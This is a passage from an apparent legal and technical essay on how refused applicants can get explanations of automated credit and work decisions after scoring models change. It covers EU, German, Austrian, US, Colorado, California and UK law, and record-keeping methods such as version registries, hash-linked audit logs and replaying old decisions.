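The lower court had found it enough that companies generally rely on the bureau's scores. The bureau objected that it would then owe an explanation whenever it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that the mere possibility of an effect is not enough. Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete automated decision that actually affected the person, and the lower court had made no findings about one. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof therefore set the ruling aside. More than seven years after the mail-order company's enquiry, the man still did not know whether he was entitled to an explanation.

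His claim now depends on evidence that a mail-order company refused to let him pay by invoice in April 2019, and that it did so because of the bureau's score. If the company allowed him to pay by invoice, he suffered no disadvantage and has no claim. The company is not a party to the case, and it may have had little reason to keep a record of a declined payment method for seven years.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar view of the law in its four SCHUFA judgments of 21 October 2026, but made the proof much easier. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case. In October 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA listing all the scores it had sent to companies about him in the previous twelve months. Across several enquiries from the same bank, the estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the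 letter didn't explain why. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed his demand for an explanation. The higher court in Dresden partly granted it and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most.

German courts had disagreed about claims to an explanation of credit scores. In April 2025 the regional court LG Bayreuth (2025) ordered SCHUFA to tell a woman each score it had passed on, which of her data it had used for each, and how it had weighted them. Two months later the Nuremberg appeal court, OLG Nürnberg (2025), was stricter, holding that there is no automated decision if the recipient treats a score as one criterion among several and has real discretion to depart from it.

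The Federal Court of Justice allowed all four of SCHUFA's appeals and set aside the parts of the Dresden rulings that had gone against it. The Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether a score had actually harmed the claimant. The Federal Court disagreed, holding that a score significantly affects someone only if another company relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract. This probably excludes the base score from the right to an explanation. If SCHUFA is correct that it never sent that score to companies, it does not have to explain it to anyone.

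A claimant would normally have to prove that the score was decisive, but people cannot see a bank's internal procedures. The court therefore introduced a presumption, according to Pfitzer. The claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one affiliated with it, made an unfavourable decision around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was the main reason unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule. The court based the presumption on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. The same principle binds Austrian courts, so the man with the mail-order company could try the argument too.

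The written reasons were also worse for SCHUFA than the result. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges rejected the bureau's general claim that explaining its weights would reveal a protected algorithm. Where a score did decide about a contract, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. A list of data types marked from "++" to "–" is not enough. According to Pfitzer, the explanation must also address obvious puzzles such as widely differing scores.

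That last requirement could matter a lot when models change. A tenfold difference between two scores for the same bank might come from a new entry in the file, the use of a different industry score, or an update to the model. If it came from an update, an explanation that left this out would hardly account for the difference. The court has thus arguably created, in passing, a duty to explain what Hatherley calls update opacity, at least when the result is as striking as this one.

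The judges found the phrase "influence the score most" too vague for a court order, so the claimants must reword their demands. They also held that the right of access doesn't cover how reliably a score predicts, which Pfitzer describes as information about the model's scientific soundness. A person can therefore learn how the old version weighed her credit cards, but the GDPR doesn't entitle her to learn whether SCHUFA replaced that version because it predicted badly.

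Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the rest, because people can examine the scoring method only after they have lost a loan or a flat. This matters less to someone contesting a decision, who has already lost something, than to someone who wants to check a new version of the model before it does harm.

### The fine against Uber

The GDPR can also be enforced without any individual winning a case about her own decision. On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, published a summary of the largest such enforcement so far over automated decisions about workers.

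The EDPB summary *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* concerns drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated automatically. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

The case began when a French human rights organisation passed complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. It moved to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about such decisions, and fined the company 824,990,000 euros. Uber has appealed.

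The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber was fined even though it had since stopped the practices, so a company can't escape the GDPR simply by changing its system before the authority decides. But a fine doesn't reverse any deactivation. A driver who wants to be reinstated or compensated for lost income still has to show what happened to her own account and why.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

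Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives a person a separate right to ask for an explanation when an organisation has made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the decision procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

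The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting and managing workers, and deciding on public benefits. The list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit bureau | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system |
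| Human involvement | The decision must rest solely on automated processing | A human may have made the decision, using the system's output |
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, with one exception |
| What the explanation covers | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
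| Right to contest | Yes, under Article 22(3) | None in the article itself |

Articles 22 and 86 differ most in practice in how they treat human involvement. If a bank employee looks at a score and then makes a genuine decision, the case may fall outside Article 22, but it stays within Article 86. Article 86 is harder to apply to credit bureaus, because if SCHUFA runs the model and the bank only receives a number, it is debatable whether the bank is using an AI system. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it fills gaps in the GDPR.

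It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act, but an amendment then postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the amendment final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the first group of high-risk duties, those concerning Annex III.

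Article 86 of the AI Act is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, not the one whose duties the amendment postponed, so one could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the chapter with the postponed duties. It is safer to assume that people can't rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027, so an applicant refused in 2026 would be safer basing her request for an explanation on the GDPR.

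### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to it and to other digital laws, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. (The amendment to the AI Act came from the same initiative but moved faster.)

The Commission wants to turn Article 22(1) from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. The conditions would be much the same as today's exceptions, except that a controller could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present a critic can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract, since banks lent without it for centuries. The Commission's wording would rule out that argument. The proposal would keep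 the right to contest in Article 22(3), which would become more important because more automated decisions would be lawful and fewer people could object to the automation itself.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council will now negotiate with the European Parliament. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Article 22 applies in its present form until the two institutions agree on a text.

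In Germany, a new provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the four judgments. It is meant to create legal certainty after the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling. In February, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026) complained that the draft failed to do so, and objected in particular to a blanket ban on using address data. A scoring model that used addresses would need a new version to comply with such a ban.

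### Whether the right reaches a version no longer in use

The wording of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports a person's right to an explanation of the model version used to judge them, even if the controller has since replaced it. A procedure "actually applied" to reach a specific result is the one the controller used at the time. The purpose of the right supports the same reading, because an explanation of the current version can mislead someone who is contesting an older decision, as it misled the applicant who read about a cut-off of 587.5.

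The demand for a concrete decision made things harder for the claimants in Austria and Germany, but it helps establish which version of a retrained model must be explained, because the date of the decision identifies the version. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof described the right as one to information about the score underlying a concrete decision. If the right covered only how a bureau scores people in general, explaining the current version might be enough, but then it would be hard to see why the courts insist on a particular refusal.

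Courts have also continued to hear disputes about old methods. The Federal Court of Justice found SCHUFA's 2023 letters inadequate for any score that had determined a decision about a contract. Hubrig argues that many observers were wrong to dismiss the judgments as being about an outdated model, because the court had settled how the GDPR applies to scoring in general.

A controller can reasonably argue that the GDPR does not require it to explain a past decision using the model version that made it. Article 15 gives access to data that "are being processed", and a score the controller has erased is no longer being processed. The phrase "logic involved" also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is any decision to explain, so there it can only mean how the system works in general. The CJEU treats these provisions as a whole, which supports reading the phrase the same way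 in Article 15. The GDPR also requires controllers not to keep personal data for longer than they need them, and it does not expressly require them to keep old models. A company that has deleted a version in good faith cannot explain it, even if the law requires an explanation.

The argument from Articles 13 and 14 is the weakest of these, because the Court went on to hold that people have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result in their own case. The present tense isn't decisive either. In *Rijkeboer* (2009), a case about municipal records in Rotterdam under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court held that people must be able to find out who had received their data in the past. It left member states to decide how long authorities must keep this information, weighing the person's interest against the burden of storage.

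The point about deletion is harder to answer. It applies less to the model than to the person's inputs, since the model's weights are usually not personal data and the GDPR gives no reason to delete them. But the old weights explain little about her case without the inputs. A court might hold that a controller must keep what it needs to explain a contestable decision, at least for as long as someone can still contest it. None of the rulings discussed here goes that far. The AI Act's logging duties may preserve some of this information for high-risk systems.

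On balance, a controller that still has the old version of the model should have to explain that version, not the current one. If the controller no longer has it, the law is unsettled. Even a complete explanation would not tell the applicant how the lender must judge her challenge, because Article 22(3) does not specify whether the old cut-off or the current one applies.

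## American and British rules on reasons and review

American credit law requires lenders to state their reasons close to the time of the refusal, so the applicant has a dated letter that later retraining doesn't change. In Europe, a refused applicant usually has to ask for an explanation, and the lender may then have to work out what an old version of its model did.

### The adverse action notice

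The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required creditors to give reasons when they turn people down. Under Regulation B, the federal regulation that implements the Act, a creditor must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice.

The notice can either give the reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so and the creditor has 30 days to reply, so the creditor might not write down its reasons until three months after the refusal. By then the hypothetical lender would have moved its cut-off three times. It would still have to give her the reasons for the original refusal, but it would be reconstructing them, much as a European lender does.

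The reasons a creditor gives must be specific. It can't just refer to its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. But the creditor doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

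Under Regulation B, creditors must keep the application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for most business loans. The regulation doesn't specifically list the model or the cut-off among the records to be kept. An applicant has five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender may have lawfully discarded her file while she can still bring a claim.

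### The score and its key factors

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision is based on a report from a credit bureau. ECOA imposes duties only on creditors, while the FCRA also covers employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who takes adverse action because of such a report (Federal Register, 2024).

The decision maker must tell the person which bureau supplied the report, and that she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. If the decision maker used a credit score, it must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores, the date the score was calculated, and up to four key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. If the number of recent enquiries was a key factor, it can appear as a fifth. When models change, the date identifies which version produced the score, provided the bureau has a record of when it switched versions.

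The key factors explain the credit score, but the lender may have had other reasons for refusing the applicant. The commentary on Regulation B therefore doesn't let a creditor give those factors in place of its own reasons.

Suppose the toy applicant lives in the United States. The lender refuses her in month three and sends a notice that includes her score, 560, and lists "amount of debts" as the main reason. She orders her credit report, finds the debt that isn't hers and disputes it without knowing anything about the model. The bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate, deletes the entry.

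But neither statute gives her a right to have the lender reconsider the refusal. She can apply again in month five with her corrected score of 580, and the lender will refuse her again because the cut-off is now 593.75. The notice didn't have to state the cut-off either, so she may never find out that she would have got the loan without the debt.

Mistakes in credit reports are fairly common. In a study that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26 per cent found at least one error that could have mattered, and 13 per cent saw their score change after they disputed an error. For about 5 per cent, the change was big enough to move them into a better risk category. The figures are old, and they measure errors in people's files, which even an accurate statement of reasons would repeat. They still suggest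 that it is worth pointing people to their files.

### The withdrawn guidance on complex algorithms

Regulation B long predates machine learning, and lenders have wondered how it applies to models that are hard to explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, addressed this in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a creditor must give specific reasons however complicated its algorithm is. A commentary on JD Supra noted that this still applies when the creditor bought the model from another company. In the second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB warned creditors against ticking the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when it wasn't the real one.

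Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025) reports that one of the agency's reasons was that guidance is generally non-binding and creates no substantive rights.

The CFPB's withdrawal of its guidance took no rights away, because ECOA and Regulation B still require specific, accurate reasons, and neither contains an exception for complicated models. But applicants no longer have an agency on record as reading the law that way. The CFPB also announced that it was cutting back enforcement, which probably matters more, because an applicant who receives a false reason is unlikely to notice.

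### Colorado's law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further than federal law by adding a right to human review. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the governor signed the bill in May 2026, and it replaces a 2024 AI law.

The act covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and public benefits, with exceptions for some insurers and health providers and for fraud prevention. It defines employment as a job that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it may not cover platform workers whom a company treats as contractors.

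The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must give notice before using it. A prominent public posting is enough. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, developer and version number, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The person can then have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

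A lender doesn't need to send two letters. If its federal notice also contains what Colorado requires, that one is enough.

A legislature has now mentioned versions, but the version number would do little for the applicant in the toy example. If it refers to the scoring model, which her lender never changes, she will get the same number in month three and month five. It would help only if the lender treated the cut-off as part of the system and gave the model and cut-off a single version number.

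The act also doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the model version used in a decision. Developers must keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, and notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. For three years after a decision, deployers must keep whatever records they reasonably need to show compliance, and these "may include" version identifiers. An identifier shows which version judged someone, but nobody can rerun the decision without the version itself.

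Colorado's attorney general is supposed to fill in the details with rules by 1 January 2027. The first draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared in August. It would have required deployers to give specific principal reasons and, if a score was one of them, the score and the data behind it. A deployer that couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons would have broken the law, which is close to the position the CFPB had abandoned.

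The August draft also required the deployer, after a correction, to perform the decision-making process again with the correct data and send the person the result. Federal law lacks this step. The toy applicant's result would depend on which cut-off the lender used, and the draft didn't specify one. "The decision-making process" most naturally means the process that produced the refusal, so she could argue for 575. The lender could argue that its process is to apply whatever cut-off is in force.

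The lender could take until month five to answer the applicant without missing a deadline. Suppose it refuses her on the first day of month three and sends its disclosure 30 days later. If she asks for a review that same day and the lender takes the full 45 days that the draft allowed, she gets her answer in the middle of month five. The draft would also have put adverse outcomes on hold during a review "where possible", which could keep a tenant in her flat but would do nothing for an applicant who never got the loan.

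Human review does not have to involve running the model. Under the act, the reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply default to the system's output. Such a reviewer could see from the toy applicant's file that the debt belongs to a stranger and approve the loan. But in one of the draft's examples, about a shop's credit card, the reviewer only confirms that the system worked properly and that the applicant's score was below the threshold. A reviewer who followed that example without checking the date of the threshold would turn the toy applicant down.

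The department replaced this draft with an interim one on 6 October. The interim draft still treats a person's final score as personal data that she can demand. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) raises several objections, including that customers could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. The Chamber also wants the department to confirm that simple threshold checks aren't covered systems. If the department did so, the act might apply to the toy lender's score but not to its moving cut-off.

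The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply. The department had offered only to focus its initial enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Other business groups made similar complaints at the hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

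Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado act's disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed and the company didn't act knowingly or repeatedly. The act gives applicants no new right to sue, though an applicant who receives a false reason can sue a lender under ECOA.

### California's regulations

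California's regulations take effect for automated decisions on the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, IAPP, 2026) describes their scope as much narrower than Colorado's. They apply only to businesses above certain size thresholds, and only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Colorado has no such blanket exclusion for decisions that a human has reviewed (ZwillGen, *Artificial Intelligence*).

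A Californian business must explain beforehand which categories of data affect the output and how it will use that output. It must also either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions tools that work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate. The regulations don't give people a special right to correct data the system used, though the state's privacy law already gives them a general one.

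After a decision, people can ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters and the output it gave them. This is closer to the European approach than to ECOA, because the business explains the decision only on request and may have retrained the system by then. Disclosing the specific output offers some protection, because people can check it against the explanation. If the business reports a score of 560 but its explanation adds up to 548, something has changed or somebody has made a mistake.

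The applicant in the toy example may not be able to use any of this, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that lenders handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy statute. The exemption covers most of the information in an ordinary loan application.

### The British safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the European Union, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Controllers no longer need one of the three European exceptions to make a significant decision by automated means alone, although they still need a lawful basis for using the data. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

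In return, a controller must provide the safeguards familiar from Article 22(3), including the right to contest the decision, and give the person information about it. These duties apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result.

The new articles set no deadline for this information and don't specify whether it must include reasons, though government ministers can add detail by regulation. People also keep their right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice has ruled that an explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied". British courts may take account of that ruling, but it doesn't bind them because it came after Brexit.

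Older guidance fills part of the gap. In *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute advised organisations to give people the reasons for a decision in accessible, non-technical language, and to tell them which data was used and whom to contact for a human review. But the guidance predates the 2025 act and was never binding.

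A British lender would have to let the toy applicant contest her refusal, but an American lender subject only to federal law would not. She would be less able to prepare her case than an American applicant, because the new articles don't guarantee her a letter with specific reasons by a fixed date. When a human reviewed her file in month five, the act would leave the choice of cut-off to that person or to a court.

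### Whether the stated reasons are true

An American notice protects the applicant only if the reasons it gives are correct. Choosing those reasons is hard because every factor contributes to the total score.

The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for a points-based model. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then lists the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose the toy lender's model has three factors, with these invented figures:

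| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed in month 3 | Average of those who just passed in month 5 | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 150 | 160 | 180 | 185 |
| Age of accounts | 180 | 205 | 200 | 190 |
| Recent enquiries | 230 | 212 | 215 | 225 |
| Total | 560 | 577 | 595 | 600 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed in month three, she is 25 points short on the age of her accounts and 10 short on debts, so the age of her accounts comes first. Debts come first if she is compared with all applicants, because she is then 35 points short on debts and 10 short on the age of her accounts. The regulation accepts either ranking. With only three factors, she would probably see both reasons, but if a model has fifty factors and the notice has room for four, the wrong debt might not appear.

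Neither method looks for the fact that would have changed the result. Removing the debt adds 20 points, and she needed 15.

The table also shows what can happen when a lender works out its reasons late. If it waited until month five and compared her with people who just passed then, debts would move to the top, with a shortfall of 30 against 20. Her file and the model are the same as before, and only the cut-off has moved. (In this case the late answer happens to be the more useful one, since it sends her to the faulty entry. It is still an answer about a comparison group that didn't exist when the lender refused her.)

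A neural network has no table of points to read, so lenders have to estimate how much each factor counted. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared popular methods for doing this, partly on German loan data. The methods often gave different answers about which features mattered most for the same prediction, and the data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way to choose between them. A lender can therefore follow a respectable method in good faith and still send out a different list of reasons from a competitor with an identical model, though the findings don't show how often real notices are wrong.

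An applicant can't detect any of this from her letter. The letter includes no averages or formula, and it would look the same if a clerk had ticked the wrong box. To check the letter, someone would have to run her stored data through the version of the model used to refuse her.

She could do more with a better letter, though. Yurrita's interviewees, when shown a list of weighted features, asked for reasons they could respond to. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's interim draft, gives an example in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A job applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she is told that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

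The equivalent letter for the toy applicant would tell her that she scored 560, that she needed 575 and that a particular debt had lowered her score by 20 points. She could work out that she would have passed without the debt, and if the lender told her in month five that the debt had made no difference, she would have the month-three cut-off in writing. ECOA allows lenders to send such a letter but doesn't require it.

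## Records that let an old decision be run again

To check a refusal letter, a reviewer has to replay the decision by running the stored inputs through the stored version of the decision rule and comparing the result with the original output. In the toy applicant's case, the reviewer would do this twice. The first run uses her file as it stood in month three, including the wrong debt, and should reproduce the original score of 560. The second leaves out the debt and gives 580, five points above that month's cut-off. Only the second run addresses her complaint, but the reviewer can't trust it unless the first matches the original score, because using the wrong inputs or the wrong version of the rule would affect both runs.

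### Four levels of record

A lender can store very little about a decision or nearly everything. In the table, each level includes everything in the rows above it.

| Level | What the lender keeps | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome and the reasons given | That the lender refused her, when, and on what stated ground |
| 2 | The exact inputs, the output and a version identifier | That her file contained a stranger's debt, that she scored 560, and whom else the same version judged |
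| 3 | The model, the cut-off and the preprocessing code, which turns raw records into features | Whether that version really gives 560, and what it gives with the true data |
| 4 | The training data, training code, settings and random seeds | How the model came about, and what equally good models would have decided |

An American lender that follows Regulation B comes close to level 2 for 25 months, though the regulation doesn't ask for a version identifier.

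Level 2 is enough to show that the debt belongs to somebody else, but it can show that the debt affected the decision only if the rule is a sum of published points that anyone can work out by hand. If the rule is a neural network, the reviewer needs the model itself to show this.

Level 4 is necessary if the applicant argues from predictive multiplicity, because somebody then has to train the other models. A lender that keeps the training data still needs to keep the old model for level 3, because training again on the same data often gives a slightly different model.

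If a loan officer looked at the score and then decided, the record has to include what the officer saw, what the officer decided and why, because a reviewer can recompute the score but can't rerun the officer's judgment.

### Keeping old versions and old inputs

Developers can keep versions in a model registry, a catalogue that gives each trained model a number and stores its files, its approval and the date it went live. The cut-off may be somewhere else, in a settings file or a credit policy, so the lender has to give every combination of model and cut-off its own version number. (Storage is no obstacle for the toy lender. Its five versions differ by a single number, so it could keep them on an index card.)

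Old inputs are easier to lose, because ordinary databases overwrite them. Suppose the applicant's file lists a debt that isn't hers when the lender refuses her in month three, and the lender deletes that debt in month five. A reviewer who then looks up her debts for month three will find only her own. Replaying the decision with the corrected file gives 580, and the reviewer can't explain why the original result was 560.

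For every value, point-in-time storage keeps the date the fact was true and the date the lender recorded it. The reviewer can then look up what the lender had on file on the day of the refusal and what was actually true that day, and rerun the decision with each. A cruder method is to save a copy of the finished inputs with each decision, which takes about 400 bytes for fifty features stored as ordinary numbers.

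Lineage records show where each input came from and which code and model processed it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain that runs from the source data through the decision to its effects. For the applicant in the toy example, the first link is the useful one because it shows who reported the debt.

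### Linking log entries with hashes

A lender that keeps its own records could change them after a complaint. For example, it might raise the recorded cut-off from 575 to 590 so that the refusal looks right even with the mistaken debt removed. Linking the log entries makes such changes harder.

The links use a hash, a short value that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data. In the design from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A checking program later recomputes the hashes in order and reports the first one that doesn't match.

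A toy formula multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the score and the cut-off, and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1.

| Entry | Score | Cut-off | Original hash | Recomputed after changing entry 2's cut-off to 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 610 | 575 | 192 | 192 |
| 2, the toy applicant | 560 | 575 | 479 | 494 |
| 3 | 590 | 575 | 518 | 623 |

If the lender changes only the cut-off in entry 2, the checker computes 494 but finds 479 in the log. If the lender replaces that hash too, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because the checker computes 623 and finds 518. The toy formula is easy to cheat, since changing 560 and 575 to 565 and 570 leaves the sum the same. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make it infeasible to find a second entry with the same hash.

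The lender could also recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards, and the log would then pass the check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere. A log that has lost its last entries also passes the check, according to *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a similar log for screen-sharing assistants. In the toy log, deleting entry 3 leaves two entries that still match.

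So outsiders need to hold some of the hashes. The lender can regularly sign the latest hash and have a time-stamping service date it. *Mandato* (2026), another design for AI agents, notes that if a qualified provider supplies the seal or time stamp, EU law presumes that the sealed data are intact. A dishonest lender might still keep two logs and show one to the applicant and the other to the regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the usual defence to a protocol by Syta and colleagues, in which several independent witnesses sign each new state of the log before anyone accepts it. A cheaper option would be to print the latest hash in every refusal letter, so that the refused applicants act as witnesses.

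Logging takes little computing time. In tests reported in *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a logging library recorded an event in tens of microseconds. At 50 microseconds each, logging SCHUFA's 340,000 enquiries a day would take 17 seconds of computing. The checker also caught every change in 2,000 random trials, as the design implies it should.

But an intact log proves only that the entries have not changed since they were written. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, built a hash-linked log for small trained control systems and could replay its records exactly. Liu warns that neither an intact log nor an exact replay establishes that the recorder was honest or explains why the system acted as it did. If the lender's software wrongly recorded 590 on the day of the refusal, the log would still pass its hash check.

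### Why a replay can fail

A replay can also go wrong when everybody is honest.

The most trivial reason a rerun gives a different score may be that the date has changed. Suppose the lender stores the date the applicant opened her oldest account, and the preprocessing code subtracts it from today's date. In month five, the code will give her two more months of credit history than she had when she was refused, and her score may rise. If it does, the reviewer can't reproduce the original 560, even with the right model and data. The lender has to store the date of the decision as an input and make the code use it instead of today's date.

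Software libraries change too. A new release might round numbers or fill in missing values differently, so the lender needs to keep the old release, or at least a list of the exact releases it used. After enough years, the old software may not run on new machines.

Computers also round, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Chips that do many sums in parallel may change the order each time. For a single score, an error in the sixteenth digit matters only if the score is exactly on the cutoff, and then the reviewer should look at the original output rather than the rerun. Training is more sensitive because each step starts from the result of the last, so tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. This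 is one reason a rebuilt model may not match the original.

Outside data sources are harder to control. If the lender got the incorrect debt from a credit bureau that has since deleted it, a new request will return a file without it. To run the decision again, the lender has to have stored the bureau's original response.

Often the model also belongs to someone else. A bank that buys a finished score can replay only its own comparison of the score with the cut-off. To replay the scoring, it needs the bureau to have kept its version of the model and to be willing to run it. A lender that sends data to a software company's model over the internet depends on that company in the same way, and the company may replace the model without the lender noticing. A lender can use the contract to require the supplier to label each answer with a version and keep that version available for as long as customers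 can contest decisions.

### Models that update all day

Online learning is the hard case because a model can go through thousands of versions in a day. If a 50-megabyte model updates after each of 10,000 cases a day, saving every version takes 500 gigabytes a day, or about 180 terabytes a year.

The lender can instead save one complete copy of the model each morning, called a checkpoint, and keep an ordered log of the data used in each update. To recover the version that judged case 6,200, a reviewer loads that morning's checkpoint and repeats the updates made before the decision. If each logged case takes 2 kilobytes, one day's records take up 50 megabytes for the checkpoint and 20 for the log, about one seven-thousandth of the space needed to save a copy after every update. Hourly checkpoints would raise the total to about 1.2 gigabytes, but the reviewer would never have to repeat more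 than about 420 updates.

A lender can rebuild the model behind an old decision by repeating its updates only if each repeat gives exactly the same result. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) tested this on language models, which are far larger than a credit model. The training program logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Starting from a checkpoint, a second run exactly reproduced all 2,775,208,960 weights of the largest model. It also reproduced the state of the optimiser, which carries information from one training step to the next. A lender needs to save that state too, because two models with identical weights can diverge at the next update if their optimiser states differ.

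The log and the list of examples, not counting the examples themselves, took up 0.019 to 0.2 per cent as much space as one checkpoint. Time was a larger burden than storage, because replaying the largest model's training took 3,192 seconds, about as long as the original run, which took 3,183.

Each experiment used a single graphics processor with fixed software, and Abdullah X doesn't claim that the result carries over to other machines or to training on several processors. The original run must also have recorded the order and the seeds, because nobody can add them later. A small credit model on one server should be easier to replay than a language model, but the operator of a platform that spreads its updates over many servers may not know the order in which they happened.

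### What the AI Act requires companies to keep

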